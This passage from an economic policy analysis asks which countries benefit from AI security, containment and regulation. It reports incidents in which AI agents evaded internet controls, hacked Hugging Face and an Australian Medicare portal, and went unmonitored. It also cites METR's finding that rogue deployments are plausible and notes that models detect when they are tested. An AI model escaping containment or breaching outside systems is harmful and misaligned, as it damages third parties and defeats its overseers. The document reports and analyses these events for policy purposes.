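The case also fits the prediction that states underpay for global benefits. *Digital Sovereignty Is Written in PHP* (Bergmann, 2026) reports that Germany is spending €108m over four years to move its federal websites onto a PHP application. In 2025 the PHP Foundation, which pays developers to work on the language, received $730,534 from all its donors. Bergmann declines to argue from these figures that PHP deserves better treatment. They cover different periods and different work, and most of the German money pays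 for moving and relaunching sites. Still, a flaw in the language would have harmed Germany however well it built its own sites. The foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, and its director called PHP "incredibly under-funded" in The Straits Times' *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with only 1 full-time staff member, director says*.

More money might not have been enough. A security audit had found one of the flaws in 2024. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that PHP's security team worked by consensus, could not agree on a fix and feared the consequences of choosing the wrong one. The foundation blamed the delay on both this way of deciding and a lack of resources.

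### When protection stops harm from spreading

*Interdependent Security* (2003), by Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal, analyses how one party's risk depends on another's precautions. In one of its examples, an airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose an aircraft to a bomb in a bag from a partner airline that does not screen its bags.

An invented example shows the same problem between two countries with connected networks. An attack would cost either country 100, and a country hit twice would still lose only 100. A country without protection has a 30 per cent chance of a direct attack. If its neighbour is unprotected, a country also has a 20 per cent chance of an attack arriving across the border, which protection at home does not stop. Protection costs 27. The table shows one country's total cost, which is its expected loss plus any spending on protection.

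| | Neighbour has protection | Neighbour has no protection |
|---|---|---|
| Country pays for protection | 27 | 27 + 20 = 47 |
| Country does not pay | 30 | 30 + 0.7 × 20 = 44 |

If its neighbour has protection, a country does better by paying 27 for its own than by accepting an expected loss of 30. If the neighbour has none, the country's expected total is 47 with protection and 44 without, so it does better without. The two countries may end up both protected or both unprotected, which is worse. If both are unprotected, either can change that by paying first, because the other will then follow. Kunreuther and Heal found that a few members of a larger group can also sometimes lead the rest to invest.

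At a cost of 35, going first no longer works. Even if one country paid, the other would not, because protection would save it only 30. Yet both would be better off if both paid, since each now expects to lose 44. When the neighbour already has protection, a country that protects itself also saves the neighbour 20, but it has no incentive to pay for that benefit because it counts only its own savings.

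The incentives change if protection also works against harm that arrives from a neighbour, as a good vaccine or the PHP patch does. Each country that protects itself then lowers the risk to neighbours that haven't, so they have less reason to spend on their own protection. The spillover is still positive, but it encourages free-riding. Contagion can therefore strengthen or weaken a country's motive to protect itself, depending on whether its own defences can stop what comes from abroad.

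### When protection sends attackers elsewhere

A small ransomware gang has to choose its targets. If hospitals in one country become harder to hack, the gang may turn to hospitals in another. Economists who study terrorism call this transference, and they have looked for it after several security changes, including air passenger screening.

US airports had to screen all passengers from January 1973. William Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961–1976*, counted 11 hijackings in the next four years and estimated there would have been 41 to 67 more without mandatory screening. By that measure screening worked very well, but the measure leaves out whatever the would-be hijackers did instead.

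In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Walter Enders and Todd Sandler statistically modelled several kinds of attack together to see whether a fall in one came with a rise in another. They used quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. After airports introduced metal detectors, hijackings fell, but other hostage-takings and assassinations rose. Stronger defences at embassies led to fewer attacks on the buildings and more assassinations of officials outside them.

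Those attackers changed their methods, but that doesn't prove they also moved between countries. In a 2006 study of the location of international terrorism after 11 September 2001, Enders and Sandler found no general shift towards poorer countries, which could afford less protection, although attacks with American casualties did shift that way. Attacks also shifted towards the Middle East and Asia. The evidence that defence changes attackers' methods is therefore stronger than the evidence that it sends them to the least protected country.

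Deflection also requires attackers to choose between targets. The millions of attempts on PHP servers look more like a search for every vulnerable machine than a choice of that kind. Installing the patch on one website probably did not make an attack on another more likely, because the attackers were going to try both anyway. AI could make such searches more common by reducing the human work in each attack. Deflection will matter more where attacks still need scarce skills, or where an attacker wants one large payment and doesn't much care who pays it.

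### Defence at home or action at the source

Daniel Arce and Todd Sandler compared defensive and proactive policies in *Counterterrorism: A Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2005). A defensive policy, such as guarding embassies, mainly protects the government that pays for it and can divert attackers to targets in other countries. A proactive policy, such as breaking up the group that plans the attacks, protects every country the group might have attacked.

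Suppose defence gives the country that pays for it a net gain of 3 but shifts harm worth 4 onto the other country. Action at the source costs 5 and gives each country a benefit of 4, so the country that pays for it loses 1. These invented figures have the structure that Arce and Sandler described. In each cell, country A's result comes first.

| | B does nothing | B defends | B acts at the source |
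|---|---|---|---|
| A does nothing | 0, 0 | −4, 3 | 4, −1 |
| A defends | 3, −4 | −1, −1 | 7, −5 |
| A acts at the source | −1, 4 | −5, 7 | 3, 3 |

A gets the most from defending whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore defend and end up with −1 each, although they could have had 3 each by acting at the source. They would have done better even if both had done nothing. Arce and Sandler concluded that governments tend to buy too much defence and too little proactive policy, even when they can choose both.

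Their result changes when attackers concentrate on one country. If A expects most of the attacks, action at the source might be worth 9 to it instead of 4. After paying 5, it would gain 4, more than the 3 it gets from defence. Arce and Sandler noted the irony that terrorists can partly solve their opponents' coordination problem by attacking one country more often than the others.

The outcome also depends on whether defence deflects harm or contains it. Suppose each country's defence gives the other a gain of 2, because attackers can no longer use the defended network as a base. If both defend, each now gets 5. Defence is no longer wasteful, but neither country has any more reason than before to act at the source. Doing so would bring the two countries a combined gain of 8, but it still costs the payer 5 and returns only 4 to it.

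The PHP case was similar. Closing a website or hardening a server defended against the flaw, while paying for the security team that maintains the language would have addressed it at the source. A government that hardened its own sites probably helped its neighbours, but would not have fixed the flaw for anyone.

### Does protection at home weaken the motive for prevention?

Suppose an event would cost each of ten countries 100, so that preventing it is worth 1,000 to the world. If resilience in one country removes 40 per cent of that country's loss, prevention is worth only 60 to that country but still 960 to the world. The country's share of the benefit falls from 10 per cent to 6.25 per cent, so it has less reason to pay for prevention, even though the world needs it almost as much as before.

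Resilience can reduce a state's spending on prevention proportionally more than it reduces the state's potential loss. In the earlier example, a large state spends £1bn on a programme whose benefit grows with the square root of total spending. If resilience takes 40 per cent off what each pound of prevention is worth to its residents, the state spends only £360m, because 0.6 squared is 0.36. No smaller state would fill the gap, since the next pound would still bring a state with a 5 per cent share only about 33p of benefit.

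Paying for resilience first can also lead a country to reject prevention that it would otherwise have chosen. Suppose prevention costs 70, resilience costs 20, and the event is certain without prevention. A country that decides on both at once should choose prevention, because 70 is less than the 80 it would lose with resilience alone (20 for the measures and 60 in damage). But a country that has already paid for resilience would save only 60 by spending 70 on prevention, so it refuses.

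A government could exploit this. Suppose two countries would each lose 100 from an event that either could prevent for both by spending 70. If one first spends 20 on resilience that cuts its own loss to 60, it no longer gains by paying for prevention. The other knows this and does better by paying the 70 itself. Together they spend 90 when 70 would have been enough, and the resilience only lets the first country avoid paying for prevention. If each builds resilience in the hope that the other will pay, neither buys prevention and each loses 80, including the 20 spent on resilience.

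Economists have studied this problem most closely for climate change, where mitigation means cutting emissions and adaptation means reducing the damage, for example with sea walls. Fredric Zehaie showed in *The Timing and Strategic Role of Self-Protection* (2009) that a country can use adaptation to shift more of the emissions cuts onto others if it adapts before emissions are decided, but not if it adapts afterwards. In *To Mitigate or to Adapt* (2011), Buob and Stephan modelled regions that choose mitigation first and adaptation second, and found that a region's income and environmental quality affect which of the two it should pay for. Ebert and Welsch also considered differences in productivity, sensitivity to pollution and capacity to adapt in *Adaptation and Mitigation in Global Pollution Problems* (2012).

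In an earlier paper, Ebert and Welsch showed that adaptation can lead a country to cut its emissions when others cut theirs. Suppose a country builds high sea walls because it expects others to emit a lot. Another tonne of its own emissions then does it little damage, so it emits more. If the others cut their emissions, it builds lower walls, and each tonne does it more damage, which gives it a stronger reason to cut too. This happens only if adaptation responds so strongly to pollution that the damage from an extra tonne falls as total pollution rises. Otherwise, a country tends to cut less when others cut more.

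Resilience that works only against smaller shocks can also make prevention more valuable. Suppose a full-scale event overwhelms every emergency service and causes 100 units of damage, while an event half that size causes 50, of which resilience can remove 40 per cent. A policy that halves the event prevents 50 units of damage without resilience and 70 with it, because the loss falls from 100 to 30. Limits on how far a dangerous capability spreads might work this way, by keeping attacks few enough for national response teams to handle.

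Response teams can also support prevention. By investigating attacks, they learn which flaws attackers use, and developers can then remove those flaws for everyone. Some knowledge also helps attackers. Bengio and colleagues warn that tools for finding software flaws can serve attackers or defenders, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which side will gain more.

The climate results come from models, but evidence of how AI resilience affects spending on prevention would have to come from budgets. An alarming incident could increase spending on resilience and prevention at the same time. Three days after the PHP release, the British government promised money for both the biosecurity lab and the AI Security Institute, which tests AI models before they are released. We can't tell from the announcement alone whether either would have received more without the other.

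### Catastrophes that leave no safe territory

These examples all assume that a country can protect something at home, which it can't do in a terminal event that would kill or disempower people everywhere. If resilience removes none of a loss of 100, prevention is still worth the full 100, so resilience gives a government no sound reason to spend less on prevention.

The same holds approximately for a prevention programme that covers both bounded and terminal events. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of happening, and residents would lose 100 in the bounded event and 1,000 in the terminal event. Preventing both is worth 1 + 10 = 11. If resilience removes 40 per cent of the smaller loss, prevention is worth 0.6 + 10 = 10.6, which is less than 4 per cent lower. For a government that considers only the bounded event, the value of prevention falls by 40 per cent. How far resilience displaces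 prevention therefore depends heavily on whether the government takes the terminal event seriously.

Recent work on societal resilience barely covers this limit. Bengio and colleagues present resilience as a complement to technical safeguards and risk management, but their chapter on it doesn't discuss a catastrophe that leaves nowhere safe. For problems of reliability and control, they suggest keeping people involved in operating AI systems so that critical services continue when those systems fail, but this helps only while people can still take over.

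*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) comes closer to addressing the problem. It looks for ways to avoid, defend against and remedy harm after an AI capability has spread, and one of its examples is a loss of control to AI systems that make decisions for people. A society that hands over decisions gradually may have time to notice and take some back, but it would have much less time if an AI system acted quickly and resisted correction. The paper presents adaptation as a complement to controls on which systems developers build and how those systems spread.

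Resilience and prevention can still compete where resilience offers no protection. A ministry with a fixed budget cannot spend the same million pounds on backup systems and on preventing a loss of control. Visible protection may also reassure voters about dangers it does not cover. Either effect could reduce prevention without weakening the case for it.

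## Who benefits when a country secures its AI laboratories?

A laboratory's security budget pays for preventing the theft of powerful models and for containing the laboratory's own AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as running code, to complete a task. The same staff and equipment often do both, but preventing theft can preserve a national advantage, while containing agents can protect people in any country with an internet connection.

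### What a thief would steal

The main target is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which encode its abilities. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, explains why they are so valuable. Developers need huge amounts of data and computing power to produce them. Training reportedly cost $78m for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200m for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a model, a thief with the weights needs only its basic design, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power. No one can then restrict or monitor what the thief does with it.

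RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, including password guessing, bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels (SLs), each based on which attackers a system at that level can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | One measure it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights stored only on servers, never on local devices |
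| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network |

In 2024, RAND considered SL5, its highest security level, not yet possible and expected it to require help from national security agencies. The experts it interviewed disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If the second group is right, spending on the most expensive security would add little protection.

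### Costs and present levels

RAND has since become more optimistic about securing data centres that only run models developers have already trained. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (RAND, 2026) proposes building such sites to SL5 and concludes that proven technology is enough to do so now. Their limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access would rule out most commercial work, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Training new models is harder to protect because researchers need to keep changing the software. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for data-centre standards that suit AI development, slow researchers as little as possible and can change over time.

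Public discussion of the cost of security is mostly about what a laboratory would have to buy or give up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, expects substantial spending on hardware, software, staff and buildings, and says that securing hardware supply chains would probably take years. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, points out that containing an intrusion and recovering from it also use computing time that could have gone to training. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, security is cheaper if builders include it from the start. Delay is therefore expensive while companies are building data centres at record speed.

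Laboratories don't publish their security levels. In *Security*, a 2025 talk, a co-leader of a task force working towards SL5 said that some weights were still on researchers' own laptops, which would fail RAND's SL2 benchmark. Bengio and colleagues found that some developers had committed to protecting weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, roughly the aim of SL3, while others had made no public commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a security standard from the frontier developer Anthropic that covered attacks by criminals, corporate spies and employees, as well as untargeted state hacking. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against states that target it specifically. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judged that AI projects were far from secure against states.

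Bengio and colleagues reported no publicly confirmed case of stolen model weights as of December 2025. RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence of safety, since many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

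### Who gains when a theft fails

Who gains from preventing a theft depends on what the thief would have done with the model. A criminal group might sell the weights or put them online. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that thieves could strip out a model's safeguards and distribute the unrestricted version at scale. Preventing the theft protects every country that the model's new users might have attacked, so this benefit belongs in g.

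A rival state might instead steal the weights, keep them secret, and use them for its own military and industry. *AI Security Priorities* estimates that such a theft could erase years of a country's technological lead. The value of keeping that lead is a home benefit, and it is excludable because the country can choose whether to share the model with an ally. Preventing the theft also denies the rival what it would have gained. This negative spillover is not included in h or g, so the formula for the world return omits it.

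Suppose security costs 10, preserves a lead worth 12 to the home state's residents and denies the rival a gain of 9. The national return is 1.2, so the state should pay. But the two countries together gain only 3 for a cost of 10. Now suppose the same security also prevents criminal misuse that would have cost the world 20, and the home state's share of that benefit is 10 per cent. Then:

national return = (12 + 0.1 × 20) / 10 = 1.4; world return after the rival's loss = (12 + 20 − 9) / 10 = 2.3

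The spending is now worthwhile for the world, but mostly because of a benefit that contributes little to the home state's decision.

Third countries clearly gain when laboratory security stops criminals, but it is less certain that they gain when it stops spies. *AI Security Priorities* argues that theft would intensify the race between countries, and a secure lead could give the leading developer time for safety tests. A third country might still prefer two strong AI powers to one if it expects the leader to use its advantage to make demands.

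RAND's security levels separate national and global benefits to some extent. SL3 is meant to stop criminals, so reaching it should bring a large global benefit. SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop states, so the extra money mostly protects a national lead. However, a state that steals weights might store them badly and lose them to criminals, which would lead to the same misuse as if criminals had stolen them directly.

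The cost of running a model also affects who would benefit from stealing it. RAND treated this cost as a small obstacle, estimating it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which training budgets stop growing while models use 100 times as much computing power to answer questions. A thief who used a stolen model as heavily as today's leading models are used would spend much more on running it than the developer had spent on training it. A small gang could not afford that, but a state with large data centres could. Preventing theft would then matter less for stopping criminals and relatively more for keeping the model from rivals.

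Even perfect protection of weights wouldn't preserve a country's whole lead, because developers also depend on algorithmic insights, the methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that these are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a brief conversation can reveal some of them. A rival that learns enough of them can train its own model without stealing anyone's weights. A government that wants the full home benefit would therefore have to restrict what researchers say as well as what leaves the data centre, which raises the separate problem of withholding research results.

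### The least secure laboratory

A thief who wants a certain capability can take it from any laboratory that has it. Suppose three laboratories have equally capable models, and each has a 20 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a year. Better security would cut a laboratory's chance to 2 per cent. The table shows the chance that somebody steals at least one model. The middle column assumes that the laboratories' risks are independent, as they might be if the thieves were disgruntled employees. The last column assumes a single determined thief who attacks only the easiest target.

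| Laboratories with better security | Independent risks | One thief, easiest target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 20% |
| One | 37% | 20% |
| Two | 23% | 20% |
| All three | 6% | 2% |

If thieves choose their targets, securing one or two laboratories protects those companies but doesn't stop the capability from spreading. This makes theft prevention close to a weakest-link good. If each laboratory's risk of theft is instead independent of the others', every improvement helps, but the last laboratory to improve makes the biggest difference.

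A national lead also depends on the security of the least secure laboratory. If all three laboratories are in the home state, a rival needs to steal from only one to catch up. If one is in an allied country, the home state may gain more from paying for security there than from adding more at home. The same applies to foreign data centres that hold copies of domestic models. IAPS expects energy shortages and permit delays to push many new data centres outside the West, where they would be especially vulnerable.

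### How long theft prevention delays the spread

Preventing theft can delay the spread of a capability only until someone else offers it freely. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download. Criminals have little reason to steal a closed model once an open one matches it. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by four months in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, published in May 2026.

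From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open AI model was on average four months behind the best model of any kind, on an index that combines scores from many tests. The lag for each day was measured from the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open model. Under a stricter test, which required the open model's estimated score to exceed the closed model's, the average lag was six months. The average gap was 8 index points, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Open models did not appear to be catching up, since Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

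In the earlier example, preventing criminal misuse was worth 20 to the world. That figure would be right if a stolen model caused harm worth 5 a month and an open model of equal ability appeared after four months. If the open model took six months, the figure would be 30. Harm would continue after the open model arrived, but the theft would no longer add to it. Four months is little time to build a vaccine factory, but in that time software developers may be able to find and fix many of the flaws the new model could exploit.

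The four-month average doesn't show how long open models will take to match any particular dangerous capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of reasoning about photographs of partly built IKEA furniture, on which open models were about seven months behind. The lag for designing a pathogen or hacking a bank might be longer or shorter than either figure. Edwards and Emberson also warn that their estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and leading companies don't always release their best models. The model most worth stealing may be missing from the index. If a thief copies it three months before its release and an open model matches it four months after its release, the thief has had it for seven months before an open equivalent exists.

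The average lag also doesn't show what would happen if laboratories became more secure. Open developers can train their models to imitate the answers of closed ones, a method called distillation, which RAND lists as one way to copy a model. If distillation explains much of their progress, preventing it would lengthen the lag. The lag would also grow if open developers stopped publishing their best models. A rival state with its own closed models may be less than four months behind, in which case stealing the leader's weights would save it less time.

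### Keeping agents in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, including one used only for internal research. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had stolen OpenAI's weights, so even perfect protection against human thieves would not have prevented the attack.

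METR (2026), an institute that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's agents. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and confirmed that the agents had coordinated a hack lasting several days. METR found that roughly 700 agents took part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into the systems of other outside organisations.

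Hugging Face lost some private data and control of some of its servers, while OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected. OpenAI had a monitoring system that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not run the system on these tests. It later calculated that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI improved the system after studying the incident, so this estimate benefits from hindsight. Still, the version it had at the time might have protected others, and we can't tell whether weak incentives or an oversight explains why OpenAI didn't use it.

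The harm in the incident passed from one company to another, which is different from crossing a border, but an agent with internet access can reach a server abroad as easily as one in the next city. The benefit of containment is therefore mostly global, including the small chance of preventing an irreversible escape. Some of the benefit stays at home, because agents also damaged OpenAI's own systems and the clean-up delayed its research.

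Unlike theft prevention, containment doesn't deprive a rival state of anything it wanted. It can help the rival if it slows the home state's developers. After the incident, OpenAI delayed some training runs and moved staff to safety and security work, at what it called significant cost. A government worried about losing its lead would count such delays against the home benefit.

Other laboratories have the same problem. METR studied the most advanced models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without people knowing (*Progress Report*, 2026). The middle column of the earlier table applies better here, because an agent's failure to escape from one laboratory doesn't make an escape from another more likely, whereas a thief can move on to an easier laboratory. Containment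 in one country therefore reduces the total risk even when other countries do little, although it can't bring that risk close to zero.

Open models make the task larger. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon be as capable as those in the incident. Anyone running one could then have a containment problem, and few of those users will have a security team like a frontier developer's.

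### Is laboratory security mostly a national good?

Guards, locks and isolated networks protect a particular building, but who benefits depends on the threat. Protection against foreign spies mainly benefits the home country, because it preserves a lead that comes partly at a rival's expense. Protection against criminals also benefits other countries, because the victims could be anywhere. The benefits of containing the AI systems themselves are the least confined to the home country.

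Many measures serve more than one of these purposes, which makes their costs hard to divide. After the July incident, OpenAI both isolated its test systems more strictly and tightened access to its weights. Limits on how much data can leave a building could stop a spy, a dishonest employee or an agent trying to copy itself. A government that pays for such limits to protect its lead therefore also helps contain agents, which benefits the rest of the world. But bribery checks on staff do little to contain an agent, and training a model to stop when a task is impossible does not prevent theft. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes monitoring and alignment in its plan as well as security and incident response, so a government that funded only the protection of weights would leave out much of what containment needs.

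Some public spending on laboratory security produces knowledge that other countries can use. In July 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft security guide, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). It carries out part of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). Foreign laboratories, including those in rival states, can follow the guide too. IFP, a US think tank, wants the National Security Agency and other US agencies to help develop thorough security audits for software. If the agencies give the resulting tools only to American laboratories, more of the benefit will stay at home. Governments can also legally require laboratories to pay for security themselves, but who pays doesn't change which countries the security protects.

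Protecting a national lead can also make containment harder to check. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks whether strong security might do harm by preventing other countries from seeing what a project is doing. METR's investigators needed access to OpenAI's premises to study the July incident. A foreign government has good reason to want similar evidence that a laboratory can control its agents, but the laboratory's own government may see foreign inspectors as potential spies.

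## Who benefits when a country regulates its own AI developers?

A country's AI rules apply on its own territory, but they can also benefit people elsewhere, because many of the people who use an AI model, or whom it might harm, live abroad. Who benefits depends largely on whether a rule covers the products companies sell in the country, the way they develop models, or the information they have to give to others.

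### Product rules, development rules and disclosure duties

A product rule covers what companies sell in the home market, wherever they are based. A government might require chatbots to tell users that they are talking to a machine, or require medical AI to pass accuracy tests before hospitals can buy it. These rules protect local users, so the protection is a home benefit. The seller pays for compliance first, but local customers are also worse off if the seller raises its prices or keeps the product out of the country.

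A development rule covers how a company trains, tests and contains a model, often before release. It might require developers to keep experimental agents off the internet. If the rule stops a model from escaping or from helping someone make a pathogen, people everywhere are safer, so most of its benefit is global. The developer pays for the extra work and delay, and customers in every country may wait longer or pay more.

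A disclosure duty requires developers to publish their safety plans, report incidents or let in outside auditors. Foreign regulators and rival laboratories can read a published plan, but a confidential report helps only the government that receives it until it shares the report.

| | Who gains | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Product rule | Local users | Sellers, including foreign ones, and local customers |
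| Development rule | People in all countries | Developers, their investors and customers everywhere |
| Disclosure duty | Whoever sees the information | Developers, in staff time, legal risk and lost secrecy |

An audit is only as useful as the tests behind it. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also describe an argument by the researcher Righetti that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. However, Bengio and colleagues found that models now detect more often when someone is testing them, so a reassuring result may mislead a foreign government that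 relies on it.

### The Medicare portal incident

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines, in what ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* describes as an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told officials that the model had run commands on the server without an account or password and had created a small test file there.

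The damage was small. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the portal held only aggregate figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor. The incident is therefore better evidence of where harm can occur than of how severe it could be.

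OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not notify Australia until 10 September, 83 days after it happened. The company said it had needed time to validate and investigate the facts. Its email went to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed it the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach a week after that. Australia's own systems had not detected the intrusion.

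Like the attack on Hugging Face a month later, this harm came from a model that the developer was still using internally. An Australian rule on AI products would probably not have applied, because nobody had sold the agent to an Australian customer. A duty to report within three days of discovery would have warned Australia by mid-August, but the breach was already eight weeks old by then. A United States development rule on containing test agents would have been the most likely to prevent the breach, and Australians would have benefited from it.

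Liability could give a developer a reason to consider the harm it causes abroad, even if its own government doesn't. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University, told Cyprus Mail that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion. A review by Australian government agencies suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. Either approach works only if Australian courts can enforce the law against the company, which is easier when it has staff, customers or property in the country.

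### Host states and user states

A state that hosts frontier developers can inspect their laboratories and order them to stop training a model, while a state that only uses their models shares the danger but cannot do either. The two also have different reasons to want rules on AI development.

Suppose a rule costs 10, has a global benefit of 100 and brings no separate home benefit. A host state with a national share of 8 per cent gains 8. Its national return is therefore 0.8, and it should refuse even though the world return is 10. A user state with a share of 1 per cent gains 1 if the host adopts the rule, so it has a strong incentive to free-ride.

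The host's decision changes if foreigners bear some of the cost. If developers raise their prices and customers abroad pay 3 of the 10, the host's residents pay 7 for a gain of 8, and the rule becomes worthwhile for them. But if delay also shifts profits of 5 from the host's residents to foreign rivals, the residents' cost rises to 12 and again exceeds their gain. These lost profits can change the host's decision even though, for the world as a whole, they are only a transfer between countries.

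User states should therefore tend to want stricter development rules than host states, because they receive few of the developers' profits and so lose less from a delay. But their hospitals and businesses also have to wait for better models, so a user state that expects large gains from AI might side with the host in wanting looser rules.

### Why restraint is costly to adopt alone

Host states also worry that a rival will build the most powerful AI first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race in which each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions.

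In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds, and if the AI doesn't succeed, it causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

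Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level p. A team that lowers its level by a small amount ε increases its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth p × e to the team, so it gains ε × p × e/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss:

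p = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1

The chance of disaster is 1 − p. The paper's main result is that this chance rises with the number of teams and with the enmity between them. It falls as μ rises, because skill then matters more than risk-taking. The table applies the paper's formulas with μ = 1, including those for races in which teams know more.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
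|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the outcome is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities. Requiring developers to publish what their models can do might therefore intensify a race. The result doesn't apply to publishing safety measures, because the theoretical model has no scenario in which teams learn about each other's precautions.

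Under the same assumptions, a state loses by acting alone. Suppose two teams with enmity 1 don't know their capabilities and both choose a safety level of 0.5. Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning and then a 50 per cent chance of success, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If one state makes its team adopt full safety while the other team stays at 0.5, the careful team's chance of winning drops to 12.5 per cent and its payoff halves to 0.125. The chance of disaster falls only from 50 to 44 per cent, because the less careful team now usually wins. If both adopted full safety, there would be no disaster and each could expect 0.5.

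Acting alone looks better if the rival sees the rule, believes it and adjusts. The rival gains less from cutting precautions because it has a head start, so its best safety level rises to about 0.82. The chance of disaster then falls to about 12 per cent, and the careful team's payoff rises to 0.33, more than it could expect from the original race. Armstrong and colleagues did not examine this case, because none of their teams can commit to a safety level before the others choose.

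A public, enforceable law could make such a commitment easier to believe than a company's promise. A rival might still doubt it, because a government can repeal the law or exempt a secret military project. The model assumes a single race with one winner, whereas real developers release one system after another and can catch up. Its percentages therefore illustrate the incentives but don't estimate the actual risk.

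An agreement could avoid the problem by making each state's restraint depend on the others'. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require strict oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The states with the leading developers, which may already suspect foreign inspectors of spying, would also have to accept the network's decisions.

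### Rules that spread through market access

A country that can't inspect a foreign AI laboratory can still set conditions for selling to its residents. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) examines whether the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, would change AI products and laws in other countries, as the EU's data protection law had done. This can happen when companies sell their EU version everywhere because a separate version costs more, or when other governments copy the rules.

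Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to apply a rule abroad when the market is large, the rule is stricter than others, the regulator is competent, customers won't give up the product over a small change in price or quality, and keeping two versions is expensive. They thought this likely for some products the Act classes as "high-risk", such as medical devices and certain systems for managing workers. They thought it less likely for credit scoring, because those markets are more regional.

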